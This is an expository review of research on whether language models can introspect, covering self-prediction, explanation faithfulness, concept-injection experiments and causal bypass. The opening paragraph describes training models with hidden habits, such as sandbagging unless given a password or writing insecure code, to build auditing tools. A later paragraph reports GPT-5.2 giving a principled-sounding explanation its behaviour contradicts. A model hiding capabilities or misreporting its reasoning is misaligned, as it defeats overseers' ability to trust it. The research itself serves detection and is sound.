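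Only a question about the model itself, though, could reveal behaviour that recent training has changed, such as writing insecure code when a typical AI assistant writes secure code. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to get better answers to such questions. The researchers train many copies of a model, each with a known habit, such as solving maths problems correctly only when given a password. They then train a single add-on that makes each copy state its habit, and test it on copies it has never been attached to. A developer could attach such an add-on to a newly trained model and directly test for any habit the model reported, but a report of no bad habits would be much harder to check.

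## Whether a model knows anything about itself that an observer could not

A newly fine-tuned model that says it writes insecure code may be right, but anyone who had read its training examples could have said the same. Privileged access would mean having information about itself that an equally informed observer lacks. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give hunger as the human example. A person knows she is hungry without looking at herself, while others have to go by her face or what she says.

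For a language model, the answer depends on what the observer may use. An observer who could run a copy of the model and record every number inside it could in principle find out anything about it, so researchers set limits. Aoki and colleagues let the observer see only the model's input and output text. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) lets the observer be a stronger model that has also learned from the first model's training data. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) allows any method that needs no more computing than the model's own.

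### Second-order monitoring

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and a report that comes from a second-order representation. A second-order representation is one that is about another of the model's own states, as in "my answer was a guess".

Their example is a program that measures the overall size of a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and prints "my activations were altered" whenever that size passes a threshold. If tampering always makes the activations larger, the program will report tampering more reliably than someone who sees only the text could. The program therefore has privileged access, but nothing in it represents the activations as a state of the network.

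Every answer a model gives depends on its activations, even its verdict on whether a film review is positive, so that dependence isn't enough to count as introspection. Singh and colleagues compare introspection to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. The accuracy of a model's reports can't show which kind of process produced them. Researchers would need experiments in which the two kinds lead to different reports and, eventually, evidence about how the network works inside.

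There are therefore two definitions to test against. The weak one requires only privileged access, and the strong one requires second-order monitoring as well.

### Internal facts that the text gives away

A fact about a model's internals can still be easy to guess from outside. For example, a model that has just written a sentence can sometimes say correctly whether its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues found that models did this by judging the style of the text. As Aoki and colleagues describe the experiment, a model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, and a model asked to write a "factual" sentence generally reported a low one, whatever the real setting. Another model given the same prompt and sentence could guess the temperature just as well.

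Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a study by Ji-An and colleagues, who computed labels for sentences from a model's activations and then showed the model the labelled sentences. The model learned to label new sentences, which seemed to require some knowledge of its own activations. But the sentences described good and bad actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her, and the labels largely matched whether the action was good or bad. When Singh and colleagues trained the labelling system on shuffled data, so that the labels no longer matched anything in the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always giving the more common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier given only the numerical codes for the input words did at least as well as the model.

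Aoki and colleagues removed the clues from the text by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they gave it a score calculated from its activations by an undisclosed rule, and it had to raise the score. Four models showed no reliable control. In one set of trials, the activations drifted the same way whether the score rewarded that direction, rewarded the opposite one or was random. This tests control rather than knowledge, so a model might still be able to report states it can't change.

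### Predicting one's own replies

Binder and colleagues asked models questions about how they would reply to hypothetical requests. For example, a model might be asked for the second letter of its reply if it were told to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", it should answer "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Untrained models did about as well as a guesser who always gives the commonest answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 correct answers about its own replies, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples about Llama. They then did the reverse, with GPT-4o as the model to predict. The test used six sets of requests that were not in the training data:

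| Model making the prediction | Right about Llama 70B | Right about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More training data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

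Two further results suggest that the models were using something besides their training examples. The examples contained only the most likely reply to each request, yet after training on them Llama could also estimate how often it would give other replies. On one task, its estimates were off by an average of 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 for GPT-4o's estimates about Llama. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which involved questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

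The researchers suggest that the model works out the reply internally and then reads off the second letter. This would explain why models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the length of a long reply or the main character of a story they would write, since these predictions would take far more than one internal step. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user who asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

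On the weak definition, this is good evidence that the model has privileged access to its short replies, at least compared with an observer that has studied its behaviour. It may not satisfy the definition used by Song, Lederman and colleagues. An observer who can run Llama could give it the request and read the second letter of the reply. This would nearly always give the right answer and would take no more computing than asking Llama to predict the letter. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their tasks have no practical use.

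The results don't require second-order monitoring. Someone can learn how she would answer "What is 7 × 8?" by working out that the answer is 56, without observing her own mind.

### Near-copies and harder questions

GPT-4o may have been a poor observer of Llama simply because the two models differ so much in their training data, design and knowledge. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and ran a test with more similar models. They used 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started.

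A researcher can use a model's word probabilities to see which of two sentences is more likely, and can also ask the model which is better English. Song, Mahowald and Hu compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model tested. On 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed, a model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of very different models, but matched its own probabilities no better than those of a near-copy. A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, gave the same result.

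This result limits what Binder and colleagues' comparison can show, but it is weaker evidence that models lack access to themselves. If two models always gave the same replies, one that predicted its own replies perfectly would predict the other's perfectly too, so an advantage in self-prediction could appear only where the copies disagree. The near-copies were OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion weights and no training as assistants. The researchers also did no fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues' models had failed without it too. A more direct sign of poor self-knowledge is that no model's answers correlated above 0.25 with its own probabilities.

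*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison with harder questions. The researchers built a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompt to look for the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 was explaining a program with the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 replies. After the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Such experiments provide questions with known answers, such as whether renaming the inputs would change the model's reply.

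Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 of these questions about themselves, and trained each on the same number about the other. On about 1,400 new questions per model, the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own. In a related experiment, a small and a large Qwen model trained on their own behaviour did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations. So the models had learned to make judgements that an attentive outsider could also make.

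These results don't contradict Binder and colleagues'. Predicting the second letter of a reply requires imagining one reply, while predicting the effect of an edit requires comparing how often something would happen with and without it. Model size may matter too. Karvonen and colleagues compared models with only 8 billion weights, and GPT-3.5, the weakest model in Binder and colleagues' study, had an advantage of 0.8 percentage points. The evidence for privileged access in self-prediction is therefore limited to short replies by fairly capable models that had special training.

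### Explaining one's own answers

If a model's explanation of an answer reflects how it decides, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted what each would say about a similar case, both with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

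normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%. The explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help, though, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The last column gives the share of the original gain that remained:

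| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, by more than chance would explain, but the advantage is small. If predictors start at 70% accuracy, the difference for GPT-5 amounts to little more than one extra correct prediction in 100. The advantage remained when the researchers turned extended reasoning off, so it doesn't depend on the model being able to reread its own reasoning.

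Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models have privileged access to how they decide, but one of their examples suggests another explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, while Claude cited several factors, including low pay, age and education. The two models then disagreed about a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company, and each model's explanation pointed to its own answer. GPT-5.2 may simply associate being new with leaving, which would shape both its predictions and its explanation even if it had no information about how it had reached this particular answer.

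Ruling this out would take a stricter control. The replacement explanations came from models explaining their own answers, so no observer was trying to explain the model in question. Also, two models that give the same answer once may not decide alike in other cases. In a fairer test, an observer would read several hundred of GPT-5.2's other answers and then write an explanation for it. If GPT-5.2's own explanations still worked better than the observer's, they would contain something that those other answers do not reveal.

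Under the weak definition, the study shows that a model's explanations contain information about the model that a single answer does not, but it doesn't compare the model with an equally informed observer. The study provides no evidence either way under the strong definition, because a model can write these explanations by thinking about patients and employees, without representing any of its own states.

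Some explanations are also misleading. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car go straight and said it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

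### Noticing a planted thought

The first two kinds of test leave room for an observer to guess. Lindsey avoided this by changing the model's activations directly, so that nothing in the prompt reveals the change:

1. He asked the model to tell him about a word, such as "bread", and recorded its activations just before it replied.
2. He subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that stands for bread.
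3. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials.
4. He added the bread pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes before the concept word appeared in its reply, where any reader could see it, and then identified the concept correctly. At the best injection strength and position in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Lindsey also ran 100 control trials with nothing injected and found no false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

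In one failure, with "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and then added that the ocean remained calm. The injected pattern affected what it wrote, but not its answer about whether a pattern was there. Very strong injections took over the reply or turned it into nonsense.

The pattern might also have made the model say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", and injections did not make it say yes more often. Random patterns, which stand for no concept, led it to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were much stronger.

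Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model knows what it meant to say. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's earlier reply and asked about it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the activation pattern for "bread" before the word appeared, the model more often accepted it as intended. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its earlier internal state. But the injection may just have made "bread" seem to fit the conversation, so the answer need not depend on a record of the model's intentions.

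The main experiment satisfies the weak definition by design, because an observer who sees only the text could not tell which trials had an injection. This doesn't show that models have such access to states that arise in normal use, when nothing is injected.

### What sets off the report

When each trial has either an injection or nothing at all, "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two with what they call a gaslight condition. They left the activations alone and began the prompt with an instruction telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

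Singh and colleagues could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey had used. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced his basic result, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms, but they also often classified the gaslight prompts as injections. That mistake is partly excusable because the only other answer was that nothing had happened. When the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, the models still couldn't tell injections from gaslight prompts. Llama mostly chose "injection", and Qwen mostly chose "nothing".

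Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran a larger set of experiments on two bigger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Counting only coherent replies, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32% at the best positions in the network. Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%.

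If the models could partly make out the concept, their wrong guesses should have been close to it, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened but not what. An injected pattern also makes a model more likely to write the word it stands for, which may explain many of the correct guesses.

One of their results counts against the idea that any oddity will make a model report an injected thought. They changed the model's earlier reply from "Ok" to the concept itself, such as "Bread", which made no sense in the conversation. Without an injection, neither model reported an injected thought. An out-of-place word was therefore not enough to prompt a report, although Singh and colleagues' prompts about an obsession had been enough for smaller models. Repeating the gaslight test on the larger models would show whether model size or the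 kind of oddity explains the difference.

Other controls were less favourable. At many positions in the network, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better positions, it sometimes agreed that it now felt as though it had hands (29%), or that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16%). It reported its own injections more often than it agreed with either statement, so the injections did affect its self-reports beyond a tendency to say yes, but the raw detection rate exaggerates that effect.

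### The circuit behind the report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. By default, "gate" features in later layers make the model answer "no" when asked whether it detects one. An injection activates other features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. A similar mechanism in Claude makes it decline by default to discuss a name, and recognising the name switches that refusal off.

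*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports that the mechanisms the model uses to name an injected concept are in later layers and largely separate from those that detect the injection. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a model can detect an injection and then guess "apple" when naming the concept.

For 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two patterns set off detection, and so did the opposite of that difference. If detection depended only on pushing the model in one direction, toward "yes", the opposite pattern would push it away and could not set off detection. The circuit is therefore more complicated than that.

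The ability to detect changes in its own activations comes from a model's later training. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1, another open model, training on examples of good answers did not improve detection. The ability appeared only after the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and it remained when researchers removed any one subject from those pairs. These results don't explain why learning from such pairs should help.

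It is still unclear whether the circuit meets the strong definition. The carriers respond more as the disturbance grows, and a strong enough response removes the default "no". This is an elaborate version of Singh and colleagues' threshold rule, but it could also be part of something that represents the model's own state. Damaging the circuit might provide evidence for that. If the model could then no longer report on several kinds of internal state, such as doubt as well as injected concepts, but still used those states normally in its other answers, the circuit would more plausibly be monitoring the model. Singh and colleagues add that even passing their three-option test would not have shown that a model monitors itself, because it might only have learned what each kind of interference looks like.

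### Whether an accurate self-model needs privileged access

A self-model can be accurate without privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar could best predict a model's behaviour from the average behaviour of other models, and a model that had learned those averages could describe itself better than any of the models did when asked. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) drop privileged access from the definition of introspection. They require only that a report reveal something about the model's inner workings and depend on what is happening inside it at the time.

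Singh and colleagues mention two philosophers who think human self-knowledge works in a similar way. According to Peter Carruthers, people interpret themselves using the same kind of inference they use on others. Alex Byrne holds that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. For example, someone who wonders whether she believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia thinks about Australia rather than her own mind.

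Byrne's method would often work for a language model, and it resembles the way Binder and colleagues' models may have predicted their own replies. It gives a model an advantage over an observer with different beliefs, so it can provide privileged access in the weak sense without any second-order monitoring. But the method can't show a model that one of its beliefs is mistaken.

Relying on an outside theory has a different drawback. A car could estimate its fuel from the distance driven since the last fill, and the estimate would usually be good, but it would miss a leak that a float in the tank would detect. Similarly, a self-description based on what models usually do would probably miss a habit that training had unexpectedly added. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found the same problem in small models that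 they had trained to report the activity of a single unit in their own network. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers set the unit to a different value, the reports often didn't change to match, particularly for units late in the network. The models had evidently been estimating the activity from other signals that normally go with it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

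Tang and colleagues fixed most of the problem by including altered values in the training, so that a model could do well only by reading the unit itself. The reports then matched the altered values and remained about as accurate on ordinary text. They were also more accurate than before on unfamiliar material, such as text in Bengali. The models learned to read only the units they had trained on, and the researchers don't claim that this involved second-order monitoring.

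Their two tests also show that the injection experiments leave out a model's natural states. A model that reports altered values correctly but not natural ones is only detecting disturbances. Lindsey, Singh and Lederman and their colleagues tested models on disturbances, but users would want to know about natural states, such as whether the model doubts an answer it has just given.
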